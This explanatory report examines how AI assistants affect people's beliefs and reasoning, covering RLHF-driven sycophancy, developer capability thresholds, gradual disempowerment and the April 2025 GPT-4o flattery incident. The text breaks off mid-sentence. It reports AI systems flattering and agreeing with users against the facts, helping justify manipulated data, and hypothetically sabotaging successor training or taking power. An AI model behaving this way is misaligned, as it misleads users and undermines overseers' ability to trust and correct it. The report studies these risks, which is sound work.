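# Early effects of AI assistants on what people believe and how they reason

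## What are epistemic effects, and what is a capability threshold?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a chatbot built on a large language model (a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next) and trained to answer requests in conversation. People ask assistants for facts, explanations, drafts and advice, and the answers can change what they believe, how sure they are, or how they find out and check things. These changes are called epistemic effects ("epistemic" means "relating to knowledge"). They can be good, as when someone asks about a false rumour and learns that it is false, or bad, as when the person leaves the conversation believing it more firmly than before.

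AI developers' safety policies mostly deal with catastrophes that a very capable model could cause or help someone cause. Their main tool is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy or a rule requires extra safeguards. Epistemic effects can arise well below any such threshold. They may still matter for safety, because people will need sound judgment to notice and correct what goes wrong in more powerful systems, and assistants already influence that judgment.

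### How training shapes the answers

Developers build an assistant in stages. They first train a model to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but has no particular tendency to be helpful. They then train it on examples of good replies. After that, they train it on human feedback, adjusting it towards the answers that people rate highly.

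In the standard version, raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Engineers use a large collection of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They fit the scores so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give an even chance, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The engineers then adjust the assistant so its answers score higher. Companies now combine this with other methods. For example, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) to train its models to reason at length before they reply (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

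A rater judges the answer on the screen, not how it will later affect what a user believes. A rater who knows the subject or can look it up tends to prefer accurate answers. Otherwise, the rater may prefer a confident or agreeable answer to a correct one, and the training then makes confident, agreeable answers more common. This is one source of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, and it can arise without anyone at the company intending it.

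### Kinds of epistemic effect

An assistant can make a person's beliefs more accurate while weakening their habits of reasoning. Suppose a woman regularly asks an assistant whether her medicines are safe to take together, and every answer is right. She learns which combinations are safe, but after a year she may have stopped reading the leaflet or asking the pharmacist. A researcher who measured only the accuracy of her beliefs would record a gain and miss the lost habit. To find it, the researcher would have to take the assistant away, or plant an error in an answer and see whether she caught it.

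Influence also differs in whether anyone intends it. A political campaign can instruct an assistant to argue for its candidate, but an assistant can also push its users one way unintentionally, because of the text it learned from or the answers its raters preferred. The effect on a user may be the same in both cases, but the remedies differ because a ban on misuse doesn't address unintended influence.

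Effects on a society are not simply the sum of effects on individuals. A small shift in opinion hardly matters to one person, but the same shift in hundreds of millions of people can change what a country believes. A rare, severe effect can ruin someone's life without noticeably changing the average. Some effects exist only in groups. If an assistant gives a thousand students the same essay topic, each student may get a better topic than they would have chosen alone, but the class loses nearly all its variety of topics.

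### How people use assistants for advice and judgment

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) write in *LLMs as Oracles* that conversational AI systems have more than a billion monthly users. They studied what happens when people bring these systems personal questions with no agreed right answer, such as whether to quit a job or whether a relationship is the right one. They analysed about 68,000 prompts from two public collections, WildChat and ThoughtTrace, and another 140,000 from 52 people who donated their chat histories.

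The researchers sorted requests by what the user was trying to do: understand themselves or others, judge right and wrong, choose or plan an action, or express themselves to someone. The first two tasks concern the user's beliefs and the other two concern actions. Within each task, they separated "oracle" requests, in which the user asks the assistant to supply the interpretation, judgment, decision or script (such as whether to leave a job), from requests for material the user could work with (such as a good place to start thinking about whether to leave).

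In the donated histories, oracle requests grew as a share of subjective personal questions over time. In ThoughtTrace, they were more common among younger users. Donors underestimated how often they made such requests, and many were surprised and unhappy when they saw the analysis of their own histories. Cheng and colleagues also drew on a separate long-running study with 95,000 prompts from 1,015 participants, in which people who had talked with sycophantic or biased models made more oracle requests. In this case, the models' manner plausibly changed how people used them, without anyone intending it.

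The 52 volunteers who shared their chat histories are a poor sample of a billion users, so the trend is better evidence that the behaviour exists than of how common it is. The count is probably low, because the researchers excluded messages in which users only described their feelings or circumstances. A larger limitation is that chat logs rarely show whether anyone followed the advice. Cheng and colleagues did not measure the consequences they worry about, which include people becoming less able to reach their own judgments and, across a society, judgments becoming more uniform and the few companies that provide the systems gaining influence.

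### What crossing a threshold triggers

An older version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a capability threshold as a level of ability, fixed in advance, that signals when a model reaches it that the risk has risen meaningfully under the existing safeguards and that the developer needs stronger ones. The details vary between companies.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In biology, for example, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools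 of 2021 offered. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model. A model at the Critical level introduces a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and it requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, rewrote its approach in February 2026. The version in effect since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has four thresholds:

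- significant help for people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons
- the ability to stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons of that kind
- AI systems in high-stakes settings that could plausibly carry out sabotage
- automation of research in key fields, above all AI research itself

For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plans include filtering weapons requests, monitoring its AI development, and publishing risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

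Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", which also cover weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. A model that reaches one needs tighter security and a review of the safety case before release.

### Levels that models have already reached

AI models have already crossed some of these thresholds. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

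The designation had practical consequences before it was official. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The reasons it gave were early evidence about Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also extended automated monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Before releasing Astra on 3 September, OpenAI announced that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cybersecurity features, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

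Astra's results in biology were mixed. It scored 48% on a test of spotting errors in laboratory procedures, above the 36% mark set by strong human experts. But it fell short on all four tests that OpenAI now uses for the Critical level. For example, it scored 0.40 on a test of predicting how mutations change the function of a human protein, below the indicative threshold of 0.60. OpenAI says such thresholds are difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts for the newer tests.

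Anthropic already applies the protections tied to its first weapons threshold. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its policy's threshold for automated research at the time, which was roughly the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

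"Before advanced thresholds" therefore has to mean before the upper levels, such as designing novel pathogens or replacing a company's entire research staff, and not before any model is dangerous. An epistemic effect is early if it does not depend on a model having reached those levels. A model that fails every test of hacking and weapons design can still mislead someone about a diagnosis or get them out of the habit of checking.

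### How the policies treat persuasion

Persuasion is the tracked ability closest to epistemic effects, but developers have disagreed about whether to track it. OpenAI included it in the first version of its framework, from December 2023. Under the old rules, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, so a high rating for persuasion could in principle have blocked a release. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and left it to other measures, such as its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Persuasion is also not one of the framework's five "research categories", which are areas OpenAI studies but does not yet track. Fortune reported that experts were split over the update as a whole. Some praised its clearer risk categories, while others, including the former OpenAI employee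 Steven Adler, had concerns.

The criteria for tracking help explain why persuasion fits badly. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, tests can measure it, and the harm would be new compared with existing tools and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Propaganda is not new, and a gradual change in what people believe, or in how carefully they check, does not hurt thousands of people at once and can in principle be reversed. A slow epistemic effect would probably fail these criteria however many people it affected.

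Anthropic left persuasion out for a different reason. In a footnote to its 2025 policy, it acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but called the capability "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. The July 2026 policy has no persuasion threshold either and covers manipulation only indirectly. At the sabotage threshold, Anthropic expects a developer's safety argument to draw on evidence that its models are not inclined to deceive or manipulate users.

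Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also lists harmful manipulation, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices align with the code and with Californian law, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. OpenAI therefore has to consider harmful manipulation under the code, although it no longer tracks that risk under its own policy.

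The Google DeepMind level and the European code mainly address strategic influence, where someone uses a model to persuade people. Neither fits an assistant that nobody has set up to do this.

### Tests of a model and effects on its users

There is a more general mismatch. Developers usually decide whether a model has crossed a threshold by testing the model, and an epistemic effect happens in a person. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, criticise current safety testing on similar grounds. Their subject is dangerous tasks, and they argue that researchers should measure how much more harm people can do with a model than without it. They recommend at least three conditions: people working alone with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. If H, AI and HAI are the average scores in those conditions, then

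uplift U = HAI / H

synergy S = HAI / max(H, AI)

The same design also works for harmless tasks. Suppose people alone answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, an assistant alone answers 80, and people using the assistant answer 60. Uplift is 60/50, or 1.2, so the assistant helped. Synergy is 60/80, or 0.75, so these people would have done better to copy the assistant's answers. Testing only the assistant would not have shown that people using it score 60. Even all three conditions together would not show whether the same people could still answer 50 correctly on their own after a year of regular use.

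The number of users matters as well. If one user in a thousand formed a false belief from using an assistant each month, a developer testing the model might reasonably call it reliable. With a billion monthly users, the same rate would leave a million people with a false belief each month.

Anthropic's thresholds now partly take use into account. It calls them "capability or usage" thresholds, and the one for sabotage applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. In the near term, Anthropic is concerned about a model working inside an AI company that tampers with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. An assistant would not meet that threshold just because millions of people consult it about their marriages.

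## Why might effects on belief and reasoning matter before AI is dangerous in itself?

An assistant's everyday influence may matter for safety indirectly, because people will decide how to build, test and restrain more powerful AI systems with whatever beliefs and habits of checking they have by then. They may handle a dangerous system better or worse when it arrives, depending on whether assistants have improved those beliefs and habits or made them worse.

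The argument rests on four premises:

1. The effects depend more on how many people use assistants, and how habitually, than on the hardest thing a model can do.
2. The people affected include those who must decide what to do about AI.
3. The effects accumulate or reinforce themselves.
4. The effects are harder to undo later than to prevent now.

If assistants change how a billion people judge things, and some of those people make decisions about AI, those effects already matter for safety. Premises 3 and 4 add a reason to act soon. Without them, someone could accept that assistants sometimes mislead ministers but still think the problem can wait, because the damage would stay small and be easy to repair.

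### Who makes the argument

The broadest version comes from Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*. Its 30 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Gordon Pennycook. They describe three mechanisms:

- Persuasion and manipulation, which cover both deliberate misuse and harm that nobody intends, such as sycophancy.
- Cognitive offloading, or handing a mental task to a tool. They think AI allows this in a way that earlier technologies did not.
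- Feedback loops between people and AI systems, and among AI systems, which narrow the range of ideas that both draw on.

Yang and colleagues expect these mechanisms to amplify one another. For example, a student who no longer checks answers is easier to mislead, and if she posts a wrong answer online, it may end up in the next model's training data.

Yang and colleagues also claim that people could lose the means of responding to epistemic decline before they have responded. A society usually deals with a new hazard by noticing it, arguing about it and agreeing on what to do, and epistemic decline damages those abilities. They apply this argument to other risks as well as AI, and say it may be critical to act before the abilities erode. They also believe AI could improve people's reasoning more than any earlier tool, but they don't expect that to happen by default.

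Forethought, a research organisation, gives more attention to the possible gains in its essay on "the good, the bad and the ugly" of AI for epistemics. The good includes tools that trace a claim to its origin or supply expert-level forecasts on demand. The bad covers unintended harms, such as large amounts of plausible but wrong text, or too much trust in an early tool that is later hard to replace. The ugly covers deliberate harms, such as propaganda, surveillance, and efforts to discredit the institutions that help people find things out.

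Forethought thinks people's beliefs and reasoning could get better or worse, because change in either direction reinforces itself. People with good information and tools can more easily recognise better ones, while people with poor tools may be unable to tell which replacement would be an improvement. AI adds further feedback loops, since today's models produce text that trains later ones, and early assistants shape what users expect, which affects what companies can sell. Forethought's historical examples are the Scientific Revolution and, for the harmful direction, cults that cut members off from friends who doubt the cult. These examples show that such loops occur, but not how often one starts and then stops.

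Lukas Finnveden made the case for early work in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He thinks most of the risk of AI systems taking power comes from "unforced errors", or mistakes by people who could have prevented it. Very few powerful people want that outcome, but many may underestimate its likelihood. He would more than halve his estimate of its probability if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the danger (beliefs whose confidence matches how often they are right). That is one person's judgment, but it shows how much the argument can depend on what people believe.

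### From small habits to a loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of where this could lead. It describes how humanity could lose control of its own institutions without any AI system seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people to function. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order. Once AI does more of the work, that dependence weakens. They compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can be less attentive to citizens whose taxes they don't need.

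Deliberate control then weakens too, because people with less economic power have less to bargain with. Problems in one area also spread to others. For example, a company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. At the end of this process, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, a loss that Kulveit and colleagues argue could be permanent.

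Individual habits contribute through many small decisions. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who formally keep their power but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Each request may be sensible. A committee member with 300 pages to read by morning might ask for a summary, which may well be better than her own hurried reading. But if her colleagues do the same, and the civil servants who drafted those pages also relied on AI summaries, it may be that nobody has weighed the evidence, even though a person signed every document. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly argues that shared knowledge is undermined by many decisions that each look reasonable, not by any single use of AI.

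Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed the process, they might not be able to stop it, because pressure in one area weakens resistance in another. They also say that societies need time to develop "antibodies" to new cultural risks, as they slowly did with spam and online radicalisation, and that AI may change culture too quickly for this. Effects on belief and reasoning would also make the process harder to notice, since someone who gets her news and analysis from an assistant would have to spot the problem partly through that assistant.

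This account depends mainly on more competitive machines replacing people in almost every role, which goes well beyond anything today's assistants do to their users, such as flattering them. Early effects on belief and reasoning could at most contribute, by leading people to hand over decisions sooner and object less. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that technical progress will continue without interruption.

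The evidence about individuals is also at an early stage. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) presents its experiments as support for gradual disempowerment, but acknowledges that earlier work had shown little about the process in individuals. Experiments on individuals can test only the first few of the many steps between a person giving up sooner on a hard task and a parliament no longer governing.

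*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a shorter route to serious harm, in which small disruptions wear down a society's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. The event need not involve AI. In a pandemic, for example, health officials need people to believe a warning and act on it within days. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that unreliable communication or lost trust can obstruct the response to such a crisis, and recommends judging information disorder by its effect on coordination rather than by the amount of fake content. This route fits present-day assistants better because it does not require AI to replace anyone.

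### Would better models reverse the effect?

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) supports the premise that reach and habit matter more than peak ability. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people difficult questions that they could always decline to answer. The questions were designed so that the AI's advice was wrong. Access to the advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to decline, whether they asked for it or just saw it on the screen. They were right only about a third as often as people without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled.

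The advice in these experiments was wrong by design, so it only had to be present and required no advanced capability. For the same reason, the experiments cannot measure how much harm assistants do in ordinary use, where many answers are right.

A serious objection is that ability may matter after all, because a more accurate assistant could turn a harmful effect into a helpful one. Suppose an assistant gets 10% of answers wrong and its users catch half of the errors, so they accept a false answer 5% of the time. If a better model gets only 2% wrong and its users stop checking altogether, they accept a false answer 2% of the time, and their beliefs are more accurate than before. The loss of checking would matter mainly if the model later went wrong on something important or someone tampered with it, because users would be unlikely to notice.

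Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, doubts that the improvement will reach the questions that matter most. Replying to Forethought, he argued that AI is speeding up fields where feedback is quick and easy to get, such as mathematics and programming, while doing much less for philosophy, long-term strategy and even economics. A program passes or fails its tests within seconds, and developers can use millions of such results to train AI systems, whereas advice on whether to sign an arms treaty may take decades to prove right or wrong. Dai counted manipulation among the skills AI can improve quickly, since a system can soon learn whether a person liked or believed what it said.

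If he is right, people's power to build things will grow faster than their judgment about what to build. Users would also come to trust assistants on questions where they can see that the answers are right, and might carry that trust over to questions where nobody can tell.

Finnveden had drawn much the same distinction between building technology and understanding the world, but he was more hopeful about closing the gap. In forecasting, for example, researchers can have AI generate many questions about the future, score the predictions once the answers are known, and train on the results. They can also run experiments on which kinds of argument lead people towards the truth. He also noted that in one test, the models of the time seemed considerably better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. Such progress would weaken Dai's objection for questions that resolve within months,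 but would do less for questions of value or decisions that a country makes only once.

*Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* takes the hopeful view further, suggesting that AI advisers that reasoned well might recognise an uncontrolled intelligence explosion as dangerous and advise against it. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. In a comment on the essay, Dai asked whether developers could make AI reason well in fields with little data without greatly increasing its general abilities. If they could not, trying to build wise advisers might bring the danger closer.

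More capable assistants could also encourage more dependence. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that solves problems before the user has put them into words could weaken curiosity, the habit of noticing gaps in one's own knowledge. But Rosen (2026), in *Is AI making us dumber?*, reports that tools designed to guide people instead of answering for them may help them keep their skills.

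So the objection refutes any claim that the effects must be bad. But it doesn't show that better models will fix everything, because people can get out of the habit of checking answers as models become more accurate.

### Do only a few people's beliefs matter?

A small number of people in AI companies and governments will make the most important decisions about advanced AI. If their judgment stays sound, it may not matter much for safety that millions of others have become worse at checking facts. Finnveden partly agrees. He especially wants leading AI companies and governments to be well informed, because they will have the strongest models and face the most consequential choices. Forethought leaves open whether good outcomes depend on improving everyone's reasoning or that of the clearest thinkers.

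The objection changes which effects deserve attention. Suppose 200 people in a government have a real say over AI policy. If an effect occurs in one user in a thousand, the expected number affected among them is 0.2, compared with 80 for a habit shared by 40% of users. Severe delusions, whose frequency researchers are still trying to establish, may therefore matter less for policy than an ordinary tendency to accept a summary without opening the document. This calculation assumes that the 200 people are typical users, and direct evidence about officials and developers would be better.

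Decision-makers also depend on information from other people, as a minister depends on her analysts. Forethought sketches a case in which an organisation never adopts a misleading AI tool, but its employees use similar ones privately. The organisation still ends up with a distorted picture because the employees' errors are skewed in the same direction. Leaders might instead keep good information to themselves and leave everyone else confused for their own advantage. Forethought does not know which outcome is more likely.

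The public still has power over the few people who make the decisions. Voters can remove a government, and Kulveit and colleagues stress that even an autocrat needs people to carry out orders. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) adds that AI can make institutions worse at taking in and responding to what the public tells them. A company's chief executive may understand a danger and still be unable to slow down if neither voters nor competitors see it. It therefore makes sense to study decision-makers separately, but their concentrated power is a weak reason to ignore everyone else.

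### Do societies correct themselves?

People learn from mistakes, rivals expose false claims, and reality eventually contradicts a bad forecast. Whether epistemic effects build up depends on whether these corrections outpace the new errors. A simple model, which is only an illustration, makes the disagreement clearer. Let D be the total distortion in some belief across a society, measured in percentage points. Each year assistants add p points, and a fraction r of the previous year's distortion carries over, including any further errors it has caused:

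D(next year) = r × D(this year) + p

If r is below 1, the distortion levels off at p / (1 − r). With one new point a year, it settles at 2 points when r is 0.5 and at 10 points when r is 0.9. If r is above 1, old errors lead to new ones faster than people correct them. At r = 1.1, the total passes 15 points within ten years and keeps growing until something outside the model stops it. People who believe in self-correction think r is well below 1, but Forethought argues that AI could raise it.

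Forethought gives two reasons. Distorting what people believe used to take a lot of human effort, and a propagandist needed willing helpers, who might refuse as the lies grew worse. AI makes this much easier and removes the need for many of the helpers. People also adapt to new forms of deception, but the technology changes faster than they do. Forethought accepts that people are not infinitely suggestible and can compare what they hear with direct experience or with what people in other countries say. But it worries that AI may make those comparisons harder.

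History gives the objection some support. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) points out that people have always handed memory and calculation to tools, and that this has usually reorganised mental work rather than caused a general decline. It also argues that generative AI differs because it explains, weighs evidence and recommends actions as well. A calculator's user still had to decide what to calculate and whether the result made sense, whereas an assistant can do both. This difference is real, but it doesn't establish that people will fail to find new ways of checking.

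People may also correct false beliefs more slowly in some areas than in others. Someone who is wrong about a train time finds out when the train leaves, but a false belief about whether an AI system is safe could last until the system causes a disaster. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) locates the main danger in feedback between people and AI models, not in model capability as such. The paper's mathematical model, like others of lock-in, produces states that are hard to leave. These results show what would follow from strong feedback, but they are not evidence that the feedback is strong in practice.

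### Is there time for slow effects to count?

Some effects look easier to prevent than to reverse. A firm that expects AI to do its junior analysts' work may stop training juniors, and ten years later have no seniors who learned the job by doing it. Kulveit and colleagues call the general pattern anticipatory disinvestment, and it can begin before the AI is good enough to do the work. *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (Solé, Ruffini and colleagues, 2026) models dependence on AI as something that spreads through a population. *Language models could trigger sudden shifts toward persistent cognitive dependence* (Primary, 2026) describes the result as a possible lock-in.

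Finnveden gives a political reason for acting early. Most people don't yet know whether a rigorous AI method for weighing evidence would support their side of a dispute. Because they believe they are right, they expect that it would, and rival parties might accept the same method and the same independent body to check it. Once the results go against one party, that party has a reason to call the method biased, so the chance to agree on a fair procedure may be lost as soon as the results are known.

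Other effects reverse quickly, at least in part. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants for accuracy and penalised errors, people sought and followed the AI's advice less and were more willing to say they didn't know. They still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. Because a small payment partly reversed the habit, it was not locked in, at least after one session.

Another objection is that AI may advance too fast for these effects to matter. If systems able to do most research arrive within two years, a decline in human skill that takes a decade will come too late to affect the decisions that count. In the illustrative model, the strength of the feedback, r, also has little time to affect the total distortion. After two years of one new point a year, the total is 1.5 points if r is 0.5 and 2.1 points if r is 1.1.

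Fast AI progress weakens the argument from slow accumulation, but not the argument from unforced errors. A board that trusts an overconfident safety summary can quickly make a disastrous choice. With little time left, the relevant effects are the immediate ones, such as false confidence, and there is less chance to recover from a mistake. Forethought makes the related point that people will have to manage faster AI progress with whatever understanding they have when it speeds up.

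If progress stalls instead, societies get more time to adapt, and the gradual scenarios no longer have the steady progress they depend on. The case for worrying about slow, self-reinforcing effects is strongest if AI advances at a speed in between, so that habits have years to form but institutions still can't keep up. Nobody knows whether AI will advance at that speed.

Some early mistakes could also persist even as AI improves. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers methods that are good enough to help build stronger methods but aim at a subtly wrong target. People could make enormous decisions on a mistaken basis, such as granting vast power to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreating ones that are. Advanced AI would not automatically correct the error, because people would use the flawed method to judge the correction.

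### Which premises can evidence test?

The claim about reach and habit is the easiest to test. Experimenters can vary a model's ability separately from how people use it and compare the results. If stronger models reliably left people more accurate and just as willing to check the answers, the claim would be a much weaker reason for concern.

Researchers can also study whether assistants affect decision-makers, by looking at how officials and AI developers use them and whether these groups accept planted errors as readily as other people do. Experiments on assistants can't settle how much everyone else's beliefs matter, because that is partly a judgment about how power works.

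To find out whether effects accumulate, researchers have to measure the same people repeatedly over months or years. One session can show that an assistant changed someone's mind, but not whether the change faded, lasted or led to others. To find out whether an effect is hard to undo, researchers have to take the assistant away or correct the false belief, then measure how much the person recovers and how quickly. They can do this for a person's skills or opinions but not in advance for a whole society, so the last premise will remain partly a forecast.

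## How does an agreeable assistant make users surer without making them more accurate?

An agreeable assistant tends to give people evidence that fits what they already think. Someone who doesn't notice this will count the evidence as independent support and become more confident, even if they were wrong to begin with. The damage is hard to estimate because the same assistants also give people useful information, which mattered more in at least one large experiment.

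### How training rewards agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a preference for agreement among raters can grow into a stronger tendency in the assistant during training on human feedback. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the technical name for this training.)

Suppose a user writes that antibiotics cure colds. Before this training, the model sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects the user. If raters lean towards the agreeing answers, the reward model learns to give those answers a higher score, r. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely:

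new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β stands for how hard the developer trains for a high score. Suppose answers that agree with the user score one point higher. A model that agreed half the time before training will then agree 73% of the time when β is 1 and 88% when β is 2. A model that agreed only 2% of the time, because it already knew the answer well, will agree just 5% of the time when β is 1. If answers that correct the user score higher instead, the same training makes the assistant more truthful.

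Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models score agreeing answers higher than correcting ones. They took factual questions, added a wrong suggestion from the user, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30–40% of the prompts. They then imitated harder training by drawing more and more answers and keeping the one with the top score. Agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score and less common on the others.

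Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared mistakes are a bigger problem when the same person writes the message and rates the reply, but they did not test this.

Researchers disagree about how strongly human ratings favour agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed ratings collected by Anthropic and found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer a rater chose. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a weaker pattern in three datasets, including Anthropic's. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%; the rest were ties. The preference for agreement was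 often strongest where the user was right, so agreeing was appropriate.

The exceptions depended on who was rating. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers, the more agreeable answer led by 23 percentage points when users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships. In a dataset from paid annotators in five countries, it trailed by 2 points. Human raters therefore don't always prefer flattery, and developers can reduce the problem by choosing raters and examples carefully.

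Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily make an assistant less agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness. The instructions for "social harmony" favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training on 20 sets of instructions like this, a small model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause inappropriate agreement, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is, only that it can occur.

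Information about the user can make an assistant more agreeable even after training. When the same researchers put a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before the user's question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Assistants that remember their users may therefore need to ignore some of what they remember when a user needs to be corrected.

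### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

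OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on 2 May, said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

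That explanation fits the theory, since people who click thumbs-up are rating replies to their own messages. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and because several things changed at once, we can't tell from its account how much each contributed.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive results and released the update. The release process included no test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

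### How sycophantic are current models?

How sycophantic a model appears depends heavily on the test. In older tests, researchers put a false premise in a question, or object to a correct answer to see whether the model changes it. Recent models rarely fail these tests. A small check reported in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found no sycophantic answers in 22 of 24 combinations of model, test and prompting method.

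Longer conversations are harder for assistants. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models by having a simulated user press them for a favourable answer over five messages. In one scenario, a user anxious about a performance review wants help justifying manipulated test data. Failure rates ranged from 26% of scenarios (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash), with GPT-6 Astra at 27%. About a third of the failures were severe, and 94% came after the first reply, so a test of single answers would have missed nearly all of them. The researchers made the scenarios difficult on purpose, so the rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

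Almost all models show a milder bias. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 102 models the same 60 messages, in which a user describes a decision and says which way they are leaning. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The bias has shown no significant trend since 2024.

Other comparisons show mixed progress. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) found that 17 models reversed their stance on between 5.3% and 55.7% of topics, with more capable models doing so less. But *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that sycophancy in Google's Gemini models rose from the second generation to version 2.5, then fell back to roughly its earlier level in the third generation. Better models seem to avoid the crudest mistakes but still tend to take the user's side.

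### Why selected evidence makes people surer

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how a sycophantic assistant can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence they see. In their model, a person starts with some evidence, d₀, and picks a hypothesis with probability proportional to how plausible it looks. They tell the assistant their guess and ask for another example. A neutral assistant would ignore the guess and draw the example, d₁, from the real world, but a sycophantic one draws an example that would be typical if the guess were true. The person doesn't know this and updates their beliefs as if the example came from the real world.

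Across many people, the average belief in any hypothesis h then stays exactly where it was:

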